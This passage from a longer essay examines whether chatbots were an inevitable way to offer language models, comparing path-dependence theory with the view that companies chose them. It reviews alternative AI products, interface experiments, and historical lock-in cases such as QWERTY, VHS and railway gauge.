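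But people who know the payoffs can still end up with the worse option. If 100 people all choose B, each gets 34, compared with 20 if they all choose A, but a person who moves from A to B alone gets about 4. It therefore makes sense to stay with A if you expect the others to stay. David had already observed in 1985 that a system could win simply because buyers expected it to. Foresight prevents a bad outcome only if people can also coordinate, for example through a sponsor they trust to make B popular.

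The argument from ownership is strong for products but weaker for designs. OpenAI owns ChatGPT, but no company owns the idea of exchanging messages with a language model. A company might not own an alternative design either, so if it spent heavily on teaching the public a different way to use AI, its rivals could copy the design once people had learned it. Liebowitz and Margolis note that patents and copyright can solve this problem, though they protect some designs much better than others. A company that already controls a widely used operating system or office program can also recover its costs by building the new design into something people already pay for.

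### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis complain that economists use evidence for mild forms of path dependence to support much stronger claims. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence by whether the outcome was inferior and whether it was remediable, meaning that correcting it would have cost less than the gain.

| Degree | What it means | What it would mean for chatbots |
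|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice has lasting effects, but no available alternative was better | Another design would have served people about equally well |
| Second | An alternative would have been better, but nobody could have known in time, or correcting the choice costs more than it is worth | Another design would have been better, but nobody could tell when companies chose conversation |
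| Third | A better alternative was known and attainable at a worthwhile cost, and people still failed to take it | Companies or users knew of a better design and could have moved to it at a net gain, but didn't |

They accept that the first two degrees of path dependence are common. The third requires someone to know that the alternative is better and still pass up the chance to profit from it. They argue that only this third degree conflicts with the standard view that markets lead to efficient outcomes, and they know of no convincing example of it.

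David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replies that the three degrees classify results, while path dependence is a property of the process that leads to them. He also finds the third degree close to incoherent, because rational people who all knew they would gain from a change, even after paying all the costs of arranging it, would already have made it. Such cases would be "as scarce as hens' teeth". He and Arthur use "lock-in" to mean a stable state that people won't leave until something from outside disturbs it. That state may be good, bad or no different from the alternatives.

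David's more important point is that an early choice may itself create the cost of correcting it later. Suppose a better design is worth 100 units more than the present one, but switching now would cost 150. By Liebowitz and Margolis's test, it is efficient to stay put, even though a little more patience at the start might have avoided the switching cost. David therefore recommends that governments help to keep options open until people know more about them, instead of trying to pick winners. The drawback of waiting is that people go without a useful technology in the meantime.

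Puffert answers the critics' point about foresight by arguing that the cases that interest path-dependence theorists usually involve people who could not have known how the options would develop. In Arthur's example with identical adopters, A can win because buyers and suppliers mistakenly believe that it will stay better. No owner of B will pay 63 units to promote it without knowing that it will improve so fast. Puffert adds that such ignorance is especially common with new products in untested markets. A language model for the general public was such a product in 2022.

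The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Liebowitz and Margolis would call Puffert's cases second-degree path dependence, and they don't deny that these occur. The dispute is mainly about whether such cases matter. Whether the outcome is remediable matters a great deal in deciding if governments should intervene in the market for AI, but much less in asking if conversational AI was inevitable. Even first-degree path dependence would refute inevitability, because it means that another design could have won.

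### What path dependence predicts for chatbots

David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, sets a higher standard than telling a story about an early lead, which is easy to do for almost any successful product. A historian has to show that several distinct paths were open, that people who took one would not soon have drifted back to the others, and that nobody chose the eventual outcome as such. The decisive act can be deliberate and rational, so long as the people responsible gave little weight to its long-run effects.

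Applied to chatbots, the hypothesis makes four predictions:

1. **Several designs were possible at the start.** At least one other way of offering language models to the public was workable, and could have lasted if it had come first. If every alternative would soon have turned into a chatbot, there was only one end state and the process wasn't path dependent.
2. **A small event gave conversation its lead.** The event has to be small compared with its consequences, such as one company's choice of format or release date. If other companies were about to give chatbots the same lead, the event affected only the timing.
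3. **A particular feedback enlarged the lead.** It isn't enough that chatbots became popular, because a better product would also have gained users. Their popularity has to have made conversation more attractive to the next user or developer.
4. **The design persists after its first advantages have gone.** If people keep using chatbots only because they remain the best option, there is no need to explain it by history.

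Several kinds of feedback are plausible for the third prediction. Users may learn how to phrase requests to a chatbot and come to expect one in every new product. Their conversations may give developers data that improves dialogue more than it improves other designs. Programmers may build software that assumes an exchange of messages. Companies may copy whatever has already succeeded, because investors and customers find it easier to understand. Each would leave different evidence, so a defender of path dependence should say which one occurred.

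This argument requires feedback that favours the conversational design as well as the company. If ChatGPT's early users made ChatGPT better, that could explain why OpenAI stayed ahead of its rivals, but not why the rivals also offered chatbots. A market can be locked in to a design without being locked in to a company, or the reverse. People could easily move from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini, for example, while conversation remained the standard design.

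The fourth prediction is the hardest to test because conversation may still have its original advantages. Follow-up questions are useful when a model often misunderstands what people want, but they matter less when it can finish a long job from a single request. If people still have to work through a chat window for such jobs, and they do better with another design when they try it, that would be good evidence of lock-in. If companies drop the chat window wherever it stops being useful, that would be good evidence against the hypothesis.

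Comparing markets that developed separately would also help. Drivers on separate islands might well settle on different sides of the road. If chatbots are path dependent, communities with little contact should sometimes have settled on different ways of using language models. But the leading developers were too closely linked for their agreement on conversation to be strong evidence either way.

The four features of a chatbot could also differ in how well they fit David's conditions. Multi-turn dialogue fits fairly well, because other software and people's habits can come to depend on it. Warmth fits less well, because a developer can change a chatbot's tone in the next version without rebuilding anything around it. Lock-in to a warm manner would therefore have to come mainly from users who had grown attached to it.

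## The case that companies chose chatbots over workable alternatives

Feedback can keep a design ahead, but a company first has to build, release and fund it. Proponents of the choice view attribute the dominance of chatbots to these decisions. Ghosh and colleagues argue that AI companies valued the ability to converse on any topic over specialised skill, accountability and the long-term good of society, and they call the dominance of chatbots "neither inevitable nor irreversible".

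### From a single answer to a single design

Ghosh and colleagues use "chatbot" to mean a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT or Claude. They exclude customer-service bots and assistants that help experts in one field without changing how those experts work. They accept that conversation suits some people well, including language learners and people with certain disabilities, but they object to making it the standard way for everybody to use AI.

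The argument starts from the fact that a chatbot usually gives one answer, whereas a search engine returns a list of pages that the user has to compare. The chatbot's user can't easily see which views the answer left out. Because the chatbot writes fluently and calls itself "I", the answer also seems to come from somebody competent. People therefore rely on chatbots too much, employers start to expect workers to use them, and investors fund them. As money and talent go to chatbots, other kinds of AI become harder to get, and people rely on chatbots even more.

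The last steps are a form of increasing returns, so the choice view overlaps with the path-dependence view. A company can choose freely at first, and that choice can make later ones harder. The two views differ about intention. Ghosh and colleagues describe the move to chatbots as deliberate, whereas David thought of path dependence as a process whose outcome nobody chose as such.

They propose several changes. Developers could build robots that do chores without prompting, and tools that people control with sliders, simulations or a visual canvas. They could divide AI into components with defined inputs and outputs, so that a hospital, for example, could inspect or replace one part without replacing the rest. Chatbots could offer several answers to a disputed question. Governments could favour specialised tools when they buy software, and could pay for computing power that doesn't depend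 on a few companies.

An appendix to the paper rates how strongly five classes of AI system are associated with nine kinds of harm. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements. They rate chatbots built on language models as strongly associated with all nine harms, and specialised systems as strongly associated with none. Language models without a chat interface are rated as strongly associated with five, including misinformation, loss of skills and environmental damage. So even by these ratings, a company that kept the language model but dropped the chat interface would avoid only some of the harm. This matters because most of the alternatives that have sold well use language models.

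In 2025, Avijit Ghosh, one of the paper's four researchers, had joined Borhane Blili-Hamelin and others in urging AI researchers to stop treating artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) as the field's guiding goal. They argued that talking about it makes a disputed goal look like one everyone shares. If generality is only one goal among several, a product that attempts every task is no longer the obvious thing to build.

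### How the bicycle got its shape

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker (1984) developed a general theory of this kind in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, partly from the history of the bicycle. They held that a new device has "interpretative flexibility", meaning that different groups understand it differently and want different things from it. This flexibility ends with "closure", when the groups stop arguing and one version becomes the normal one.

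The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s had a huge front wheel, and the rider sat on top of it. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists the groups that mattered to its history, including manufacturers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling. The athletic riders saw the bicycle as a chance to show skill and nerve, while many others saw it as dangerous. A historian would therefore have to specify a group before judging whether it was a good bicycle.

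The air-filled tyre shows how closure can happen. According to UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of university teaching notes, John Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration. Few people liked it, because it was ugly and hard to make, and racing cyclists didn't care about vibration. The racers adopted it when it turned out to be faster, so it won by solving a problem that Dunlop hadn't set out to solve. After 1898 people took the air tyre and the diamond-shaped frame for granted.

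In 2022, language models still had interpretative flexibility, meaning that different groups saw different uses for them. Many of OpenAI's customers saw them as a way to produce text, and some programmers saw them as a way to finish a line of code. OpenAI added dialogue so that people could ask follow-up questions, but the public may have liked it for another reason, such as not having to learn how to write a prompt. If so, chat resembles the air tyre, which was introduced to reduce vibration on bicycles but caught on because it made them faster. By 2026, most people meant chatbots when they said AI, which roughly fits the definition of closure, when one view of a technology becomes dominant.

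The bicycle also shows the limits of the theory. Groups of people decided that speed mattered, but the air tyre was faster regardless of what they thought. The bicycle's history also explains how one design won without showing that another could have. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a later review of the approach, adds ideas from political economy and the study of organisations, because the structure of an industry also shapes its technology. This matters for chatbots because very few companies could afford to train a large language model, so their preferences counted for far more than most users' did.

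### Why harmful and feasible aren't enough

Even if Ghosh and colleagues are right that chatbots do a lot of harm and that other designs are feasible, companies wouldn't necessarily have adopted those designs. Companies often sell harmful products when the harm falls on other people, and much of the paper is about harm of this kind, such as higher electricity bills near data centres. If anything, this makes the companies' choice of chatbots more predictable.

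Even if an alternative was feasible, companies may not have seriously considered it, and choosing it may not have had a lasting effect. Some of the paper's best examples also appeared after ChatGPT, including Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions from documents users upload, and Anthropic's Claude Design, which lets people edit a generated design directly. These products are good evidence of what companies can do now but weaker evidence of what they could have done in 2022.

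The fact that an outcome reflects companies' values does not mean it could easily have been different. If ten companies could each build either a chatbot or something else, all ten want to grow as fast as possible, and chatbots grow fastest, then all ten will build chatbots. Each company has made a choice and could fairly be blamed for it, but the outcome was still close to inevitable once those ten companies were in charge.

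A defender of the choice view can answer this in two ways. One is to show that a company with different values could have led the field, which is hard to establish. It is easier to show that another product would have suited an ordinary company that wanted users and money. For that purpose, a viable product needs four marks:

1. It attracts users.
2. It pays for itself, or its revenue grows fast enough that investors will cover the losses.
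3. It keeps improving.
4. It serves many tasks.

It would be unfair to demand a profit from the alternatives alone, because the chatbot companies would also fail a stricter test of whether a product pays for itself. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, reports that Anthropic's revenue and losses are both rising. The company has also promised to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

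Ghosh and colleagues could reasonably object to the requirement that an alternative serve many tasks, since they dispute the value of generality. The requirement belongs in the test because a product that did only one thing couldn't have replaced the chatbot. But several specialised products together might have, so they should also be tested as a set.

### Products outside the chat window

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, is the best-known scientific system. The company has published free predictions for about 200 million proteins, and two of its researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. AlphaFold attracts users and has improved through several versions, but it does one job for one profession and can't help with everyday tasks such as writing a letter.

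Code completion is a much closer competitor. Microsoft's GitHub released a preview of Copilot in 2021 and began charging for it in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Copilot originally read what a programmer had written and suggested the next few lines. The programmer accepted the suggestion with one key or kept typing. It had no persona, and the programmer didn't have to ask for anything.

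Completion also suits a base model better than chat does, since a base model already continues text. If chatbots were inevitable partly because they were easy to make, completion should have been at least as likely.

Copilot has done well commercially. TechSpot's *Satya Nadella argues that Microsoft's AI bet is paying off* reports that it has 4.7 million paying subscribers, 75% more than a year earlier. At the original price of $10 a month, they would pay about $560 million a year. By mid-2026 it had 50 million users and its revenue had grown by more than 60% in a quarter, according to a report carried by Webull, an investment platform. Those users may not all be active, since Windows Report's *GitHub Copilot Hits 20 Million Users as AI Coding Market Heats Up* notes that an earlier total included everyone who had ever tried the product. GitHub has also added a chat panel and agents since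 2021, so the recent figures don't measure code completion alone.

Among products for the general public, writing tools built on GPT-3 came closest to rivaling chatbots. A customer typically chose a template, such as a product description, filled in a few boxes and received a draft. There was demand for this kind of help, since nearly half the prompts in OpenAI's sample for InstructGPT were requests for a piece of writing. Jasper, one of the largest of these companies, raised money at a valuation of $1.5 billion in October 2022. ChatGPT came out six weeks later and did much of the same work for free, and Jasper cut staff the following summer. One company's difficulties are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that a general chatbot can easily take over the work of a template tool. Jasper also depended on OpenAI as a supplier, and OpenAI had become its competitor.

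NotebookLM is harder to judge. It can help anyone who works with documents, and it cites the user's own sources, which partly addresses Ghosh and colleagues' complaint about unexplained answers. But people still ask it questions in a chat panel, and because Google sells the fuller version as part of larger subscriptions, it is hard to tell whether it would survive on its own.

The coding agents of 2025 and 2026 have the best commercial record. A programmer describes a job in ordinary language, and the agent reads and edits the relevant files, runs the program, looks at any errors and tries again. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, had run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of more than $2.5 billion in February 2026. That was about 18% of the company's total and more than double the figure at the start of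 the year. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest driver of the company's growth. EconoTimes puts the company-wide figure at about $81 billion by the end of October but gives no breakdown by product.

Whether a coding agent counts as an alternative to a chatbot depends on which features are compared. It takes input in ordinary language, allows multi-turn dialogue, and often refers to itself as "I". But it needs little affective design, because its customers are paying for working code. Under Ghosh and colleagues' definition it could be classified either way, since it is a tool for experts but runs on the same general-purpose model as the chatbot. The success of coding agents is therefore good evidence that a language model can earn money without affective design, but poor evidence that it can do so without conversation.

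| Product | Attracts users | Pays for itself | Keeps improving | Serves many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Yes, among biologists | No, largely free | Yes | No |
| Code completion | Yes | Growing revenue | Yes | Programming only |
| GPT-3 writing tools | Yes, before ChatGPT | Briefly | Relied on OpenAI | Many kinds of writing |
| NotebookLM | Probably | Unclear | Yes | Work with documents |
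| Coding agents | Yes | Fast-growing revenue | Yes | Mainly programming |

None of the non-conversational products in the table clearly has all four marks. Most fall short on the range of tasks they can handle, which is the chatbot's greatest advantage.

### Whether specialised systems have declined

Ghosh and colleagues write of "the decline of specialized systems" but give no figures for it. If they mean that fewer people use such systems, the evidence suggests the opposite. Copilot has grown quickly. AI weather models, which the paper uses to illustrate an older tradition, have also moved into daily use. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running one alongside its conventional model in 2025.

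AI inside ordinary software has also reached a very large number of people. Microsoft told investors in October 2025 that 900 million people a month used AI features across its products, while 150 million used its Copilots, the family of products it sells as assistants. The two counts overlap, and "AI features" is a loose term that may include minor functions.

The claim is more plausible if it concerns specialised systems' share of money, talent and attention, which can fall even as those systems grow. Showing that the share fell would require several years of investment figures by type of system, which the paper doesn't supply. A falling share would support Ghosh and colleagues' worry about concentration, but it wouldn't mean that the alternatives had failed.

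### Experiments with other interfaces

Sales figures depend on a product's price, brand and maker as well as its design, and experiments can hold more of those other factors constant. The main alternative researchers have tested is direct manipulation, in which people act on visible objects and controls instead of asking an agent to act for them. Designers had already argued over the two approaches in the 1990s.

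*DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023) compared a replica of ChatGPT with an interface, also called DirectGPT, that added direct manipulation to the same model, GPT-3.5. In DirectGPT, the text or picture stays in one place on the screen. A user who wants a synonym selects the word and types "synonym", and only that word changes. The instruction becomes a button that the user can apply to other words, and an undo button reverses mistakes. Twelve people edited text, computer code and simple drawings with both interfaces, completing 288 tasks in all.

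Participants took an average of 56 seconds per task with DirectGPT and 1 minute 57 seconds with the ChatGPT replica. They also needed about half as many prompts (1.90 against 3.67), and the prompts were much shorter. They reached the three-minute limit in 8% of tasks with DirectGPT and 35% with the replica. They rated their results as clearly closer to the target with DirectGPT for text and drawings, but almost equally close with either tool for code, perhaps because a programmer can easily name the part of the code that needs changing.

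The experiment favoured direct manipulation in some respects. Three of every four tasks called for changes to particular parts of a text, program or picture, which pointing suits. All twelve participants had programmed and used ChatGPT before. Participants still typed instructions to DirectGPT, so the result supports combining language with pointing rather than removing language.

In an incidental finding, eight of the twelve participants wrote to the ChatGPT replica as they would to a person, with thanks, encouragement or polite requests. They stopped when they used DirectGPT, although the model was the same, and one of them said it felt "more like a tool". At least part of people's social response to chatbots must therefore come from the interface, which a company can change.

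In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a more ambitious alternative, a system that answers a question by writing a small interactive web page. Someone who asks how to learn the piano gets a practice tool instead of several paragraphs of advice. The researchers used 100 questions and had 428 people compare the web pages with ordinary chat replies. The raters preferred the web page to a reply from Claude 3.7 in 84% of cases and preferred the reply in 12%. Against GPT-4o, the figures were 69% and 30%.

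Some of that margin probably comes from appearance, since the web pages had their largest lead in visual appeal. To keep the comparison simple, the researchers also removed the interactive elements that Claude 3.7 would have produced in 26% of its replies. Raters judged single answers rather than months of use. One preferred chat because it was what most people already knew, a small sign that habit makes switching harder. For questions about advanced machine learning, raters chose the generated page only half the time.

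Chat does better in some other settings. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, gave 134 managers in manufacturing three problems about factory data. Some used a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and the rest used a dashboard of charts and filters. On the easiest problem, the chatbot group averaged 81 seconds and the dashboard group 118. On the two harder ones, the chatbot group was slightly slower, but the differences could be due to chance. The managers found the chatbot less mentally tiring, but that advantage also shrank as the problems got harder. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups.

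The researchers suggest that a dashboard helps with hard problems because it keeps many facts in view at once, while a conversation gives them one after another. But everyone did the problems in the same order, so the dashboard group may instead have caught up through practice. A smaller, earlier study, *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), found the chatbot clearly faster in only two of four tasks.

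In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) had 73 students carry out 16 jobs on a website's control panel, such as editing a post or deleting a user. One group had only the ordinary controls, a second could also use an AI assistant if they wished, and the researchers told a third to rely on the assistant as much as possible. The assistant saved people clicking and scrolling but didn't make them significantly faster. Differences between individuals accounted for about half the variation in how much people used it, more than differences between jobs did.

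That result also matters for the path-dependence view because, in Arthur's model, small events have a large effect only when preferences are fairly evenly divided. If some people like to delegate and others like to do things themselves, whatever the job, there may have been enough support for more than one design. But we can't infer how the wider public would have divided from 73 students on one website.

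*Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) tested a system that guides people within a complicated program instead of giving them instructions in a separate chat. The system cut the average time per task from 242 seconds to 182. An agent that carried out the whole task by itself was faster than either, so this third design may replace both.

Together, these experiments weaken the idea that chat won because it was the best interface. Chat works better on some tasks and worse on others, and people often do best with a mixture. But all the experiments used tasks that the researchers had picked and an interface built to suit them. A company launching a general product in 2022 didn't know what people would want to do with it. A text box would accept any request in words, while each new kind of visual control would have taken time and money to design. That advantage may have been decisive, but the experiments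 can't measure it.

### Rivals and descendants

An alternative that exists only because of chatbots isn't evidence that the world could have done without them. NotebookLM and Claude Design came from companies that were already selling chatbots. The generated web pages needed a model that could write a working page on request, which the models of 2022 couldn't do. DirectGPT is a better candidate because it ran on a model of ChatGPT's generation and its basic idea was old. Masson and colleagues trace the mixing of pointing and language back to "Put-That-There", a 1980 system in which people moved shapes by speaking and pointing. A company could probably have built something like DirectGPT around when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

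Code completion and the GPT-3 writing tools were true rivals to chatbots because they used the same family of models and had paying customers before ChatGPT. AlphaFold also came before ChatGPT, but it competed with chatbots only for researchers and computing power.

Coding agents descend from both lines. By 2022, programmers were already paying for Copilot, which ran on a language model. But the agents of 2025 and 2026 run on models that companies trained as assistants, with money that became much easier to raise after ChatGPT. Consumers who use chatbots may have paid for little of this directly. According to Axios, Anthropic attributes its growth to business customers, who will pay more than consumers. Without ChatGPT, coding would probably still have become a large business for AI companies, though perhaps more slowly.

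But few people write code, so a successful coding business wouldn't have changed most people's first experience of AI. The more promising alternative is AI built into software they already had. Gmail had been finishing people's sentences since 2018. With the language models of 2022, a word processor could have rewritten a selected paragraph, or an email program could have drafted a reply, at the press of a button. Each feature would have been narrow, but together they could have had all four marks, and existing subscriptions could have covered at least some of the cost. This design didn't need a persona, but it needed a company with hundreds of millions of users, such as Microsoft or Google, to move first.

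## What the best-known lock-in cases show after their critics

If Microsoft or Google had been first to put language models into ordinary software, people might have stuck with that design, or they might have moved to chatbots within a year or two. Arthur's model shows that an early lead can last, but not how often this happens in real markets. Economists have therefore argued over a handful of historical cases, especially the typewriter keyboard.

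### How QWERTY won

The standard English keyboard is called QWERTY after the first six letters of its top row. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. Each key on his machine swung a metal typebar up against the underside of the paper, where the typist couldn't see the result. If a bar jammed there, every further keystroke printed the same letter again. Sholes began with an alphabetical keyboard and kept rearranging it to reduce the jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over production.

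According to David, QWERTY held a weak position for years. The typewriter that used it cost $125, and the United States had only about 5,000 of them at the start of the 1880s. Rival makers soon sold typewriters with no typebars to jam. Two of these, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, had the Ideal keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, and over the next decade the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer it too.

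David attributes QWERTY's lock-in to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which teachers adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. Offices had little reason to pay for training that an employee could take to another job, so they bought machines that the available typists could already use. New typists then learned the keyboard that most offices had.

David also called QWERTY "the wrong system", citing a keyboard that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, had patented in the 1930s. US Navy experiments in the 1940s seemed to show that retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

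### The evidence for a better keyboard

Liebowitz and Margolis attacked that evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They searched for the Navy's report in the Library of Congress and the National Archives, and finally got a copy from an organisation called Dvorak International. Their shorter account, *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), describes the report's contents.

Fourteen Navy typists retrained on the Dvorak keyboard and went from 32 words a minute to 56 after 83 hours, a gain of 75%. Another 18, who started at 29 words a minute, had extra training on QWERTY and gained 28%. But the Navy measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Some of the QWERTY group's early improvement therefore counted as part of its starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the averaging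 at the start, by itself, cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half.

"The Fable of the Keys" also found that Dvorak was the Navy's top expert on time-and-motion studies during World War II. Earle Strong, a professor who later ran his own test, reported that Dvorak had conducted the Navy experiment himself.

The Navy's result was hard to believe in any case, because an investment that pays for itself in ten working days returns more than 2,000% a year. David's point that typists can take their skills elsewhere explains why an employer might refuse to pay for training if recovering the cost takes years, but not if it takes two weeks.

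Strong tested the Dvorak keyboard in 1956 for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government. Ten typists retrained on it for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old speed. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matched skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong advised the government against switching.

Twenty people is a small sample, and the test was about whether employers should retrain existing staff. It is weaker evidence about which keyboard a beginner should learn, because the Dvorak group had old habits to overcome. Three other studies estimated Dvorak's speed advantage at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%, and the ergonomics expert Donald Norman told Puffert that QWERTY was about 10% less efficient. For someone who types 60 words a minute, the difference is one to seven words a minute.

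In a 1973 study at Western Electric, six typists were 2.6% faster on the Dvorak keyboard after 104 hours of training. At that rate, a person who types for an hour a day would save about a minute and a half daily and need 11 years to recover the training time. Even a 10% gain would take about three years to make up for it, so switching is rarely worth the trouble. This fits the fact that hardly anybody rearranged their keyboard when computers made it almost free to do so.

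So David was wrong about the size of the mistake, but his account of how QWERTY won has held up better. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed the role of independent typing schools. They mainly attacked a popular story that QWERTY became the standard because Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist, won an 1888 contest in Cincinnati on a Remington. That story is certainly false. Within months Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different keyboard. But David had given the contest only a modest role, as an advertisement for touch typing.

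It is still uncertain who taught typists in the 1880s and 1890s. If typewriter makers did, any of them could have trained typists for its own keyboard, and the schools' preference for QWERTY would have mattered much less. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that makers had the chance to train typists, and note that some were still finding jobs for typists in 1923. Puffert replies that they give no evidence that makers offered lessons while QWERTY was winning. David's mechanism is likely on the present evidence, though he documented only part of it.

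### Accident or design

The typebars in Sholes's typewriter hung in a ring, and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam. The ring had only 44 places, so some of the 26 letters had to be neighbours. In *QWERTY and the Search for Optimality* (2013), the economist Neil Kay argues that Sholes chose neighbours that rarely occur together in English, such as F and V.

Kay tested this on Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words. He counted how often neighbouring letters in the ring came one after the other in the text. The QWERTY layout of 1873 produced 146 such pairs, or about one in every thousand words. Dvorak's layout on the same ring would have produced 2,358. The alphabetical layout on a slightly later Remington would have produced 10,214, or one in every 14 words.

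The comparison is strong evidence that QWERTY was an excellent layout for the typewriter of 1873, and that somebody designed it with care. But it puts Dvorak's keyboard at a disadvantage, because he designed it for the machines of the 1930s.

Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, examined about 600 letters and other documents belonging to Sholes's business partner, James Densmore. The letters refute the old story that Sholes wanted to slow typists down, since he and Densmore often discussed how to make the machine faster. However, they hardly mention the layout. Galbraith and Kay think the partners were protecting a trade secret, because a patent on the layout would have revealed the principle behind it. That may be right, but the lack of discussion is weak evidence for it, since the partners would also have written little about the layout if they saw it as one small repair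 among many.

These critics conclude that QWERTY was neither inferior nor path dependent. The first conclusion is fair for the 1870s, but the second doesn't follow, because David never claimed that Sholes arranged the letters at random. David described a layout that solved a mechanical problem and stayed in use after that problem was gone.

Some of the best evidence for David's view comes from Kay himself. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (Kay 2011) called the layout a near-optimal answer to "a serious but transient problem" and found that the evidence strongly supported David and Arthur. Kay's 2013 paper adds that QWERTY jammed badly on the front-strike typewriters that replaced Sholes's design from the late 1890s. Makers kept the layout anyway, so resistance to jamming can't have been their reason.

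Sholes, the inventor, also came up with an alternative to QWERTY too late. Kay reconstructs the layout from two of his later patents and finds that it would have cut the risky pairs in Twain's book to 59, compared with 238 for the Remington of 1896. The patent office issued both patents in 1896, after Sholes had died. Kay writes that the industry was already moving quickly towards lock-in by the late 1880s, and that the gain over QWERTY would have been small.

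Galbraith and Kay have another explanation for QWERTY's long life. Typists are faster when they alternate hands, and QWERTY makes them do so for many common letter combinations. Galbraith and Kay also doubt that any rival is enough better to justify switching. Both points explain why people keep QWERTY today, but a layout can be good enough to keep and still owe its position to history. Liebowitz and Margolis count this as the mildest of their three degrees of path dependence.

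The argument over QWERTY has lasted partly because, if markets often settle on bad standards, governments have a reason to step in. Arthur, who published a comment on Kay's work in 2013, described QWERTY as part of a proxy war over the role of government in the economy.

### VHS and Betamax

Sony launched its Betamax video recorder in 1975, and the Victor Company of Japan (JVC) followed with VHS in 1976. Neither machine could play the other's tapes. In 1990, Arthur used the contest as a thought experiment. Rental shops stocked more films in the format that more people owned, and new buyers chose the format with more films. If Betamax had the better picture, as many people believed, the market picked the worse system.

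Liebowitz and Margolis answered that VHS won because it recorded for longer, since the first VHS tapes lasted two hours and the first Betamax tapes only one. They also collected considerable evidence that Betamax wasn't the better system for ordinary buyers. They point out that Betamax came first, which is a problem for a theory about the power of early leads.

*Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) shows that VHS was already far ahead when sales and rentals of recorded tapes began to take off in about 1982. In the late 1970s, three-quarters of American video recorder owners bought no recorded tapes, because they mostly used the machines to record television. The figures below show each format's share of combined VHS and Betamax production.

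| Year | Betamax | VHS |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 61% | 39% |
| 1977 | 56% | 44% |
| 1978 | 40% | 60% |
| 1980 | 34% | 66% |
| 1982 | 28% | 72% |
| 1984 | 20% | 80% |
| 1986 | 4% | 96% |

Rental shops therefore can't explain how VHS got ahead. Cusumano and colleagues think VHS would probably have won in the long run without them. But the shops did prevent Betamax from surviving as a second format for people who wanted to record broadcasts or make home movies.

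The lead came from a different kind of feedback, among manufacturers and distributors. Sony wanted other companies to adopt its finished design, and it would not build machines for them to sell under their own names. When Hitachi asked for a licence in July 1975, Sony refused because the machine still needed work. JVC built machines for Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi, and let its partners help improve the design.

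In February 1977 the American company RCA asked Matsushita, JVC's parent, for a recorder that could record a whole football game. Matsushita put 70 engineers on the problem and within two months had doubled the playing time to four hours. RCA chose VHS, and General Electric, Magnavox and others followed because they thought the format RCA backed would probably win in America. By 1978 the VHS group had about two-thirds of Japan's capacity to make video recorders.

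Playing time therefore contributed to the feedback, because RCA wanted longer tapes and other companies wanted the format RCA had chosen. Sony's playing time passed four hours in March 1979, about a year and a half after Matsushita's, but by then Sony was well behind. Puffert concludes that the companies' strategies were contingent decisions, made with limited foresight, and that feedback then enlarged their effects. Liebowitz later replied that the larger VHS cassette was a permanent advantage, because at any given playing time it let the tape run faster and so gave a better picture. If he is right, VHS might have won even if Sony had treated Hitachi better.

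The case also shows how little an early lead can matter in a fast-growing market. By the end of 1977, manufacturers had made about 170,000 more Betamax machines than VHS machines. In 1984 alone, they made 29.5 million machines across the two formats.

### Railway gauge

Railway gauge, the width between the rails, is the best example of an accidental origin. More than half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. Puffert traces this to the engineer George Stephenson, who had worked on a coal tramway near Newcastle that happened to use it. Stephenson kept it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for early railways in Britain, continental Europe and North America.

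Stephenson's rivals for the contract had proposed a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches, so there was a serious alternative. Puffert argues that railway history worldwide would have been different if the rivals had won, or if Stephenson had learned his trade on almost any other tramway.

It is harder to show that the difference would have lasted, but railways allow a comparison that most cases lack, because some regions did start with other gauges. Australia and Argentina each still have three regional standards, and Spain's gauge differs from France's. Railways copied the lines they connected to, even when their own engineers preferred something else. Where railways later agreed on a single gauge, it was always one of the earliest.

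The reasons for choosing other gauges often didn't last either. In the late 1830s, builders wanted broader track to fit more powerful locomotives, but designers soon worked out how to build such locomotives for narrower track. From the 1860s, other builders wanted narrow track for tight mountain curves. Both ideas left some regions with their own gauges.

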